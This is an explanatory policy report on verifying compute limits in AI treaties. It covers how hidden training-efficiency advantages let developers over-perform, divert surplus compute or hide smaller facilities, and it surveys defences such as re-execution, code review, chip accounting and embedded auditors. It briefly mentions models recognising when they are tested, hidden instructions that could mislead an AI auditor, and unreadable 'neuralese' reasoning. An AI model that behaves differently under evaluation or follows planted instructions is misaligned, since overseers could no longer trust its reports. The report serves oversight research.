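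For estimates of h, this means the lag between models can be shorter than the lag between the methods that produced them. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI reports in an April 2026 essay that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models took about 4 billion tokens.

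How much distillation helps is disputed. Distilling R1 into Qwen models reduced pre-training compute several-fold on a science test and a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test. The smaller distilled models lost much of R1's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, a distilled model nearly as large scored 62.1%, and the smallest scored 33.8%. Epoch concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, but less than tenfold, across a broad range of skills.

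Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom the essay cites, agrees that this much data from Claude could meaningfully improve a model's later training. But he argues that distillation only partly explains the Chinese developers' progress, because strong reasoning usually also requires a model to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale. If he is right, the developers also needed good methods of their own, and the true h is closer to what the compute figures imply. If distillation accounted for a factor of six in the comparison between R1 and Claude, the corrected h would be about 1 rather than 0.16.

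Imitation also narrows the gap, by spreading the methods themselves. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI doubts that such copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because large companies also copy small ones. But h depends only on methods, so imitation can bring it close to 1 while the difference in capability remains large.

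### Unpublished data and unreleased models

*Beyond the Binary* notes that many open-weight releases omit the training data. If better data has driven much of the recent progress, a verifier that relies on published work could be further behind than the model lag suggests. However, a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind it, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how companies can protect their methods from theft.

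Comparing release dates also understates a closed developer's lead, because the developer has a new method before releasing any model trained with it. If public methods trail released closed models by four months and the developer has already used a better method internally for six months, the lead is ten months and h is 2.4 instead of 1.4.

In November 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic's research. Its estimate of the trend in the company's capabilities was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Globaia. Such models may owe part of their advantage to larger training runs, which raise C without changing h. An outsider could not separate the two effects without knowing how much compute was used to train the unreleased models.

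## Why a hidden efficiency advantage can make a violation look like compliance

An efficiency advantage gives a developer better models for the same compute. It can also make a forbidden or undeclared training run look like a permitted one. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The purpose of the rule is to limit what AI models can do, but the rule counts something else, the operations used in training.
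2. The verifier judges what those operations could achieve by the training methods it knows.
3. The developer has better methods.
4. The verifier cannot see them.
5. The finished model does not reveal how efficiently the developer trained it.

If all five are true, the developer can get more capability than the verifier believes possible while its records of chips, hours and operations look normal.

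### Objections to the premises

Many compute rules do not try to limit capability. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a way to choose which models to examine. They would let regulators require precautionary safeguards above a threshold, but only if developers could drop them once they proved unnecessary. A developer whose better method keeps it under such a threshold avoids scrutiny, but it has not exceeded any limit on capability.

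The premise fits bans better. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Four specify compute thresholds, and all four would prohibit training above them: 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^25 in another proposal and 10^27 in the other two. Even a ban's threshold may correspond only loosely to a particular level of capability, since Scher and colleagues expect better methods to keep improving models trained at the limit they propose.

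The second premise is about how the verifier interprets its figures. To check whether a run stayed under a limit, the verifier only has to count operations. Efficiency matters when negotiators choose the limit, and when the verifier decides how much unexplained chip time to tolerate or whether a declared run could really have produced the declared model. Even then, a cautious verifier can assume that the developer's methods are better than any it knows. The premise therefore describes a choice that the verifier can change, though doing so has drawbacks.

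Developers have a reason to acquire better methods and keep them secret. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes algorithmic advantages as AI companies' main protection against competitors. A limit on training compute would not remove this incentive, and MIRI researcher Barnett (2025) concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much.

But the developers with the most compute do not always have the best methods. Epoch AI points out that smaller developers, short of compute, are pushed to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a failed experiment in a huge training run costs a large laboratory far more. Its examples are two techniques that DeepSeek has published. Large laboratories, however, can test more ideas and check whether they still work at scale, since most of their compute goes to experiments. If private methods are only four months ahead,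 h is about 1.4, but a single discovery could raise it much further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress, and caution that another such advance could come with little warning.

Training methods are harder for inspectors to monitor than chips, but they are also hard for their owners to keep secret. According to RAND, algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise, so they are much harder to contain than a model's weights. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* adds that people can often memorise them. It guesses, very roughly, that about 14% of algorithmic progress would leak even from a data centre whose researchers and auditors could neither leave nor send information out.

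Leaks weaken the fourth premise, but a verifier cannot rely on them. The verifier needs to know about a method while the developer is using it, and a competitor or a foreign intelligence service may learn the secret long before the verifier does.

Finally, the verifier can test the finished model. An unexpectedly capable model points to either a better method or undeclared compute. Testing works well when the developer has used its whole advantage to build a better model, but not when it has built an ordinary model with less compute, because the results will then match what the verifier expects. Models with similar scores can differ fivefold in compute, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 do. Scher and Thiergart also note that a verifier testing a rival's model must make sure it has the right one, and that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage.

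### Three ways to use the advantage

In **over-performance**, the developer declares its training run truthfully and keeps to the compute limit, but the model is more capable than the people who set the limit thought possible.

A developer with a secret, more efficient training method can train a model of the expected capability with fewer operations than the verifier expects. It can then declare the expected number and use the surplus chip time for undeclared training.

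The developer trains a model at an undeclared site. Because its method is more efficient, it needs fewer chips and a smaller facility there, so the verifier has less to find.

Over-performance requires no deception about compute, but using the surplus requires a false declaration and running the smaller facility requires hiding chips. Baker and colleagues' framework checks for these last two violations separately, because the surplus is an undeclared use of a declared data centre, while the smaller facility is itself undeclared. They expect a violator to try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch it. An efficiency advantage increases the violator's gain, because each undetected computing operation produces more capability.

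### An example with a limit of 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's draft would. A developer has a hidden efficiency advantage of h = 2.8, equivalent to a one-year lead at the historical rate of progress. The verifier knows only public methods, the best of which is the reference method, with A = 1.

If the developer uses the whole limit, its effective compute is

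10^24 × 2.8 = 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The model is as capable as one that would take 2.8 times the permitted compute to train with public methods. This is over-performance.

To match the best model that public methods could produce within the limit, the developer needs only

10^24 / 2.8 ≈ 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

If a developer declares the full 10^24 FLOP, it has about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP left over. The private method works for undeclared training too, so this surplus gives the developer about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. The hidden model could therefore be more capable than any model the verifier thinks possible within the limit, even though its training took fewer than 10^24 operations.

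For any limit L, the surplus is L × (1 − 1/h) and its effective compute is L × (h − 1), which is greater than L whenever h is greater than 2.

| h | Effective compute at the full limit | Compute needed to match the best public result | Surplus | Effective compute of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (four-month lead) | 1.4 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^23 |
| 2.8 (one-year lead) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
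| 7.2 (one advance like the Transformer) | 7.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^24 |

With a four-month lead, the hidden model would be weaker than the declared one. Training it would still break the MIRI draft, which requires approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but the violator would gain little from a single run. However, the violator could combine the surplus compute from several runs. At h = 2.8, two declared runs at the limit would leave a total surplus of about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for a hidden run that breaks the ban outright.

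The surplus grows in proportion to the limit. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the surplus at h = 2.8 would be 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than six times California's threshold for a frontier model. The efficiency advantage may also be greater in larger training runs, since some methods help more at scale.

The smaller facility needs fewer chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 100 A100s at top speed for a year. With a hidden efficiency advantage of h = 2.8, about 36 A100s could train an equally capable model in the same time.

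On these figures, a developer is likely to prefer over-performance, which gives it an effective compute of 2.8 × 10^24 in a single model that it can sell openly. The surplus gives it 1.8 × 10^24 in a model that it has to hide, and it risks punishment for a false declaration. If a rule covers only operations, a company that wants the most capable model therefore has little reason to cheat. The surplus becomes more attractive when the rule also restricts capability, or when the developer wants to keep the model's existence or purpose secret. Capability tests could therefore lead a determined violator to choose a hidden run over over-performance, unless the verifier also checks how the developer used its chips.

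### Where the argument fails

A developer that trains a surprisingly good model with 10^24 FLOP has complied with a rule that bans only larger training runs, although it may have defeated the ban's purpose. Training such a model is a violation only if the rule also covers capability or methods. The MIRI draft covers methods, so inspectors would check that runs below the ban but large enough to need approval used only approved techniques, and they would treat a new technique as evidence of prohibited research. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can face extra duties for an unusually capable model below the compute threshold, but training one is not a violation.

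Some runs will be neither clearly allowed nor clearly illegal, because rules on capability and methods leave more room for argument than a count of operations. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* considers a developer that insists a run is allowed when it is arguably illegal. It argues that the developer could much more easily get the run past a few overstretched government auditors than past a public with access to the records.

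The surplus disappears if the verifier can account for all chip use. In the example, the verifier would find that the declared run took only 3.6 × 10^23 operations and that the chips had performed another 6.4 × 10^23 that the developer had not explained. It would not need to know what either amount could achieve, so the value of h would make no difference. The surplus comes from incomplete accounting, which a better method makes more useful to a violator.

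Accounting for computing is still incomplete. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, judges that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to build and install special verification hardware and set up a data centre that both sides trusted. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, published in October 2026, calls it an open question how tightly physical measurements such as power use can limit the amount of hidden computing.

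The larger the hidden efficiency advantage, h, the less unexplained chip use the verifier can tolerate. A site with 10,000 A100s can perform about 8.1 × 10^24 operations in 30 days at top speed. Suppose the verifier wants to rule out any hidden run with an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP. It can leave about 12% of the site's capacity unexplained if h is 1, but only 4.4% if h is 2.8.

Complete accounting at declared sites does not reveal an undeclared one, so the smaller facility is the hardest of the three problems to solve this way. The problem can arise even when the developer's method is not secret, because public progress also shrinks the clusters that a verifier must monitor, by a factor of three a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A verifier that knew the private method in the example would know to look for 36 chips instead of 100, but would still have to find them.

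Estimates of how many chips a state could hide are speculative. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips under its proposed deal, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A comment on the project's *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. With h = 2.8, 1.4% of the world's AI compute would be equivalent to 3.9% running public methods. That would be a serious gain for a covert project, but a shortage of chips would still limit it. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably do not exist today, though they expect this could change as governments recognise the stakes.

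### Safety margins and their cost

A verifier that cannot measure h can assume a value for it and set a lower limit. If the intended limit is L and the assumed advantage is m, the new limit is L / m. A developer with an actual advantage of h can then reach an effective compute of

L × h / m

in a single run. This is no more than L as long as h is no greater than m. With m = 2.8, a limit of 10^24 FLOP becomes about 3.6 × 10^23.

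The margin most restricts developers without secret methods. A developer using public methods would be limited to an effective compute of 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 64% less than the original limit, while one whose secret method gives it h = 2.8 could still reach the full 10^24. This gives developers another reason to look for secret improvements. A verifier could reduce the unfairness by keeping the original limit for developers that prove their methods are no better than public ones.

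Choosing m is also hard. For a one-year lead, Epoch AI's range for the rate of progress gives an advantage between 2 and 50, which corresponds to limits between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The lower limit is only twice the size at which runs begin to need approval under the MIRI draft, so it would ban most of the training that the draft is designed to permit under supervision. But if the verifier chooses m = 2.8 and the developer has h = 10, the developer can still reach 3.6 times the intended effective compute.

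Margins for different problems multiply. To guard against violators who combine small amounts of undeclared computing from several places, Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer, for example by halving the thresholds used in each check. If the verifier halved the training limit and also divided it by m = 2.8, the limit would fall from 10^24 to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

A margin is less of a burden when a threshold only triggers duties. Dividing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by 2.8 would lower it to about 3.6 × 10^24. Models the size of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would then be above it, and their developers would have to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but could still train them. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run at the new threshold would cost about $2.5 million instead of $7 million, so more small developers would face these duties.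 Heim and Koessler consider this kind of burden, along with the growing cost of oversight, a reason to raise thresholds over time. Baker and colleagues accept that regulators may need conservative thresholds when they cannot target dangerous models precisely, but want regulators to reassess them regularly.

The verifier could instead apply the margin to unexplained chip use. At the example site with 10,000 A100s, it would keep the training limit at 10^24 FLOP and reduce the tolerated share of unexplained capacity from 12% to 4.4%. Honest developers could then train models as large as before, although they would have to keep more precise records and accept closer monitoring. This would guard against a hidden run at a declared site, but not against over-performance or undeclared facilities.

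### Whether it has happened

No developer is publicly known to have used a secret efficiency advantage to hide a violation of a compute rule. One reason is that there have been few rules to violate this way, since no government bans large training runs and existing thresholds only trigger duties.

A violation would also be hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary testing system all lacked an independent technical means of checking whether developers reported their training compute accurately or disclosed every relevant run. The lack of known violations is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. A company that uses a better private method to stay under a reporting threshold would be especially unlikely to appear in any record of violations, because it has usually done nothing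 illegal and has no duty to tell anyone.

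## Showing secret methods to inspectors without publishing them

A developer can close the verification gap and still keep its lead over competitors by showing its method only to the verifier. But a verifier who understands the method can pass it on, so researchers have looked for checks that let the verifier judge a training run without revealing the method.

| Check | What the verifier learns | Risk to the developer's secrets | Readiness |
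|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a sample | Whether the declared computation took place | High if the test facility leaks, otherwise low | Early prototypes |
| Reviewing training code | What the method is | Very high with human reviewers, lower with automated ones | Human review possible now, secure automated review not yet |
| Accounting for chip hours | How many operations the chips performed | Low | Partly developed |
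| Testing the finished model | Whether the method seems unusually efficient | Low | Available now, but imprecise |

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Re-execution tests whether the developer's records are true. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes fitting devices called network taps to every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. Each tap computes hashes of the passing data. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, but can later pick some at random and require the developer to submit the original data to a sealed facility. In the version Cankaya describes, computers there repeat the declared computation and check whether it produces the recorded result.

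A small sample is enough to catch lying on a large scale. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of its records, however large the data centre is. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^24 FLOP, divided into 100,000 equal segments. Checking 300 segments by repeating them takes 0.3% of the original compute. Falsifying 1% of the segments would hide 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval for a run. To catch a tenth of that amount with the same confidence, the verifier would need 3,000 checks, which would take 3% of the original compute.

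A developer that declares 10^24 FLOP when its better method needed only 3.6 × 10^23 is much easier to catch. About 64% of the declared work never happened, so three random checks would expose it 95% of the time.

A cleverer violator would put the hidden training inside the declared run, by writing a program that trains two models and describing it as one that trains a single model. Every segment would then re-run correctly, because the chips did execute that code. Even a perfect match shows only what the chips computed, so someone still has to work out what the computation was for. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open research problem.

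Neither the developer nor the verifier wants to trust the other's computers with this work. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three arrangements. The developer can repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can repeat it inside an enclosure that the developer controls, or the developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

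The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* favours a data centre that both sides have verified, possibly on neutral ground. Cankaya doubts that rival states can share trusted chips, because arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust and have managed only very simple devices. In Cankaya's design, the developer, the verifier and a third party each install their own computers in a small sealed area at the developer's site, and no result leaves until the computers agree.

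Much of the necessary equipment exists, but nobody has yet built a complete system and tested it against attacks. Taps on a data centre's outer connections would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. The hardware firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system for repeating computations. Repeating a computation exactly also requires records of details such as the software versions and how the developer divided the work among chips. Cankaya has shown that exact repetition is possible for a small language model answering queries. Training is harder to monitor, because the chips exchange far more data with one another.

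### Reviewing training code

A human expert who reads the training code learns the method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists code review among 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research. In one version, inspectors would examine all the training on monitored chips and confirm that every algorithm was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The review would not cover hidden chips, so a secret laboratory could still develop a new method on a few of them. The laboratory would risk discovery if it then used the method in a large run on a monitored cluster.

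Scher suggests protecting trade secrets by having an AI system read the code and report only findings relevant to compliance. Companies already use AI reviewers to look for bugs, and some of these tools could be adapted. The inspectors would need to know that the AI had read the right code and that nobody had tricked or corrupted it. Re-executing the code helps confirm that it is the right code, since code that reproduces the recorded results is very likely the code that ran.

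A verifier who recognises a new method may still not know how much it helps. To estimate h, the verifier could use the sealed facility to train some small models with the private method and others with the best public one, then compare the compute each method needs to reach the same score. The facility could then release only a range, such as "two to four times as efficient". But small tests can understate the benefit of a method that, like the Transformer, helps more at scale. A verifier could test several sizes to see whether the advantage grows, but would still have to extrapolate to larger models.

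Reviewing code also misses advantages that come from data. Scher cites proposed techniques for proving which data a developer used to train a model, but says they need more research. Even with such proof, the parties to an agreement might struggle to define which improvements in data count as a new method.

### Accounting for chip hours

Chip-hour accounting can expose hidden training without revealing the method, if the accounts are complete. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with an independent estimate based on sensors such as power meters.

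The estimate depends on knowing how fast a well-run cluster can perform a given task, which is considered another open problem. A developer that secretly runs its chips faster than the verifier assumes could use the extra capacity for hidden work. Re-executing a sample of the task in detail can correct this by showing how heavily the task used the chips.

A verifier can also check that a machine has no spare memory for hidden work. The verifier fills the machine's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of that data and times how long the machine takes to return them. If the machine kept a hidden model in memory, it would have to store some of the random data elsewhere, and fetching that data would take longer. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would interrupt their normal work for tens of minutes, and that filling their solid-state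 drives would take hours.

Cankaya thinks totals such as a model's training compute are too coarse to expose covert development on their own, so the design captures evidence of individual computations. Collecting this evidence is much more burdensome than checking compliance with a compute threshold. It makes more sense for an agreement that also restricts methods or uses.

### Testing for unexplained capability gains

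A verifier that cannot see the training method can still predict the finished model's score from the declared compute and the best methods the verifier knows, then test the model. A score much higher than predicted could come from a secret method, undeclared compute or distillation from a stronger model. This check could begin immediately because the developer only has to let the verifier query the model.

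Scher identifies two main weaknesses. Researchers cannot yet predict reliably what capabilities a given amount of compute, data and algorithmic progress will produce, and newer models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Scher concludes that the results can justify further investigation but cannot prove anything. The comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4 suggests that the margin of error is wide. The test might detect an h of 10, but it would miss the 1.4 that comes from a four-month lead.

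Capability tests are therefore most useful for deciding who should face more intrusive checks. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate anomalies, because some may have innocent causes. Cankaya gives the example of a hash that fails to match because a cosmic ray changed one bit in a computer's memory. If inspectors treated every such fault as cheating, the agreement would collapse, but if they excused every fault, a violator could blame its cheating on faulty equipment.

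### Filtered Transparency and Algorithmic Security

The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 transparency plan (2026) offers two designs in which US and Chinese auditors work inside the laboratories. In the first, Filtered Transparency, nearly all AI research takes place within a guarded boundary that contains both the researchers and their computers. The auditors see enough to confirm that each country is keeping to the deal. Information can enter freely, but only three things can leave:

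- model weights, which go to separate data centres that serve the public
- auditors' reports, which both sides approve and may partly redact
- people.

An auditor's report could bring h down to 1 for the receiving government without describing the method. The auditor would only need to write that a run used a technique about three times as efficient as anything published. But both sides have to approve the reports, so the developer's government could insist on removing that sentence. An agreement that relied on this design would need to specify that neither side could redact efficiency estimates.

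The AI Futures Project is also concerned that, under Filtered Transparency, the relatively few researchers inside the boundary would have to find every flaw in a developer's safety case (the argument that its system is safe) without help from outside experts. It is also concerned that companies would still profit from secret methods, and so would have a motive to convince officials that a risky method was harmless.

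The second design, Algorithmic Security, also stops people and reports from leaving the site, and researchers and auditors cannot communicate with anyone outside. Model weights still go to the data centres that serve the public. Reports cannot leave because someone could hide parts of a model's weights in their wording. The AI Futures Project expects that researchers and auditors who came and went would tell their governments about most of the algorithms, so they must stay on site.

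Each government would then have to let its auditors make decisions that it could not review. An auditor who found a violation but could neither stop the run nor raise an alarm would be useless, so in practice the design would need an exception allowing at least one of these actions. The AI Futures Project thinks algorithmic secrets are extremely difficult to protect from the most capable states. It prefers a third design, Total Research Transparency, which would make almost all research public.

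### Ideas short enough to remember

The main objection to admitting inspectors is that a valuable training method may be short enough to memorise. The Chinchilla advice, to increase a model's parameters and its training data at the same rate, fits in one sentence but made large runs several times as efficient. An inspector from a rival state could memorise such a method and take it home without carrying anything a search could find.

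Weights are easier to contain than ideas because they are so much larger. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. Leaking it through a hidden channel that carried 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years, compared with about a second for a one-sentence idea. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically limit hidden channels out of a data centre to less than a few thousand bits a second. But he warns that even a few bits could matter if they leaked from the verifier's own machines, which handle the developer's secrets.

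An inspector could not memorise a dataset of trillions of words, but could remember the idea of filtering web pages with a particular kind of classifier. Secrets also lose value over time. If public methods kept improving at their historical rate, they would close a one-year lead in a year, so keeping inspectors on site for that long would protect most of the secret's value. But if the leading researchers all worked in secret, public progress would probably slow and the secret would stay valuable for longer.

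Software that the parties can erase afterwards could replace the human inspector. Cankaya discusses a system called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The system depends on security features built into chips, which Cankaya does not expect rival states to trust, and the files could contain hidden instructions that mislead the auditor. Cankaya would instead have each side run its own reviewing software and compare the verdicts. Researchers have also built an AI inspector that uses measurements such as power and temperature to tell whether a cluster is training a model or answering queries, but recognising an unfamiliar training method is much harder.

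Limiting the answers has a precedent in nuclear arms control, where engineers built a system called CIVET that analysed radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed. But small disclosures add up. If inspectors can choose their questions freely, 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among a million, so the parties would have to fix the questions or cap their number. A machine rigged to give wrong results could also leak a bit of information with each one, so Cankaya wants a limit on how many faults the parties will tolerate. Even a correct answer can help a rival, because a finding that h is about 5 reveals that a fivefold improvement exists and may persuade the rival to look for it.

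Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the developer's data away from the verifier's machines, but they are slow. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. The same chip could run that pass in under a second. Random sampling makes the computation manageable. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips producing proofs for a fleet of 200,000 could show in a day, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of the fleet's answers to users broke the rules.

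Secret training methods pose bigger problems for zero-knowledge proofs than speed. Standard zero-knowledge systems hide a model's weights but require the verifier to know its architecture, which the developer may also want to keep secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture too, but only for convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images. All of these results concern models that are already trained. Proving that a secret training method is no more efficient than public ones would also require the developer and the verifier to agree on an exact test of efficiency.

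### Audits within one country

A national regulator faces a weaker version of the objection, because its inspectors do not work for a rival state. They might still pass secrets to a competitor or take a job with one. Companies already manage this risk in mergers, where "clean teams" read confidential files but stay out of decisions in which the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend similar arrangements for independent auditors who check AI developers' safety and security claims. They propose four levels of assurance:

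| Level | Basis of the audit | Rough cost | Undisclosed training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks' work, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 | Not detected |
| 2 | Months of work, based mainly on direct evidence | $1 million or more | Not detected |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring of all the company's activities | Several million dollars a year | Major runs detected if compute accounting is adequate |
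| 4 | Tamper-evident records, several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Even fairly small runs detected |

Level 1 matched the best existing practice in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. At level 2, auditors still assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could study a declared training method closely and still miss a second model trained with the surplus compute. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They designed level 4 with agreements between the United States and China in mind.

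The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. Their stated purposes do not include measuring algorithmic efficiency, so a regulator that wanted to know h would have to request it. Auditors may also need better tools for examining secret material. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tested software that protects both the developer's and the evaluator's information, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

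In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposed that permanent teams of outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories with access similar to that of employees. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these teams would check whether a company followed its stated practices, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. The proposal went further than Anthropic's June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked only that independent evaluators review developers' own tests and risk reports. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also admit such evaluators, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports.

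The September plan asked companies to begin voluntarily. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The other four are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents the five as a minimum.

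Permanent evaluators could keep up with private methods better than periodic auditors, because someone who works in the laboratory can see a new technique before the company finishes training a model with it. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for the regulator, whereas Amodei's evaluators would come from third parties. If the third-party evaluators reported only on safety practices, the government would learn nothing about the efficiency of private methods. A foreign government would have even less information, since it would have to trust another country's evaluators or send its own.

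## Publishing frontier methods to everyone

Publishing a frontier method lets every verifier learn it at once, including foreign governments whose inspectors no laboratory would admit. Inspectors inform only the government or regulator that sent them, and they have to be trusted to keep the method secret. But publication also reveals the method to competitors, rival states and covert projects.

AI companies used to publish much of what a verifier would need. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic later built their models on it. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Fist, Khan and colleagues cite both examples in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, and consider public disclosure about AI development minimal today for both open-weight and closed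 models.

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish far more than they did even then. In July 2026 it proposed Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that includes its preferred design, Total Research Transparency. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

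### How Total Research Transparency would work

The design separates the data centres where companies develop AI from inference data centres, where finished models serve customers. Inference data centres run only approved models. Users can send them any request, but only verified model outputs can leave, so the weights stay inside. Customers' conversations do not become public.

All training and experiments take place in research data centres. Technology companies still own and run them, several to a campus, while US and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices make sure that each company logs its work. AI systems that do AI research also run there. The logs go into three databases:

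| Database | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights, models' internal activations, some datasets and some training settings | Nobody directly, not even company staff |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, documentation, prompts and AI systems' written reasoning | People working inside the site |
| Transparent public | All information that enters or leaves the site, and a log of researchers' activity | Everyone |

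Anyone can request an item from the transparent internal database, or ask an AI to search it and write a short report. Whatever leaves the site also goes into the public database. The site can send out only about one megabyte a second, and an auction allocates this capacity.

Members of the public can also buy computing time in the research data centres, with the same access to frontier development as the companies' own researchers. For example, they can watch a model's loss fall during training or run their own experiments on partly trained versions.

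The limit on outgoing data barely slows the spread of methods. Ten megabytes of training code could be sent in ten seconds, whereas a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, would take almost two years. The limit protects weights less well than datasets. A thief with the whole channel could send a trillion-parameter model, stored at eight bits per parameter, in under 12 days. The design therefore protects weights mainly by keeping them out of the channel and by making a copy of everything sent public, which would force a thief to disguise any stolen weights.

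Total Research Transparency makes the training method public but keeps the weights secret, which is almost the reverse of an open-weight release. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin praised Plan A for mandating open source, as thezvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, but the plan does not mandate open weights. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, the AI Futures Project explains that open weights would be easier to abuse than published code, because removing the safety training from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new model from that code.

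### How publication would shrink the overhang

Publishing a company's methods raises A(public), which raises the baseline a verifier uses to judge a training run. If the methods became public a week after the company first used them, its lead would be about a week. At the historical rate of progress, that gives h = 1.02, compared with 1.4 for a four-month lead. A discovery as large as the Transformer could still give h = 7.2 for that week, but a week is too short to train a frontier model.

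This does not make any run less capable, but a regulator that knows the method can lower the compute limit to match.

Publication also brings in more people to check the logs. They would be harder to fool than a few auditors, especially since some would work for competitors.

An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by an evaluator at METR, describes how limited outside checks are now. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR could only ask companies questions with an obvious connection to that risk, so it could not simply ask them to describe their training process in detail. The companies could redact their answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss the answers. With public logs, outsiders would not have to guess which facts would matter.

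The third effect is that a company has less reason to pay for research if competitors can copy a better method at once. The AI Futures Project gives the example of "neuralese", in which models reason using internal numbers, which people cannot read, instead of words. Many researchers would prefer to avoid it, but each company has a reason to investigate it in case a competitor does. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was seriously attempting it, and would gain no lasting advantage from doing so itself.

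Krier objected that publishing frontier methods would remove the commercial reason to develop new algorithms. The project replied that this is "a feature, not a bug". It would rather have most progress come from additional chips, because governments can count and guard chips, whereas nobody can make people forget an algorithm.

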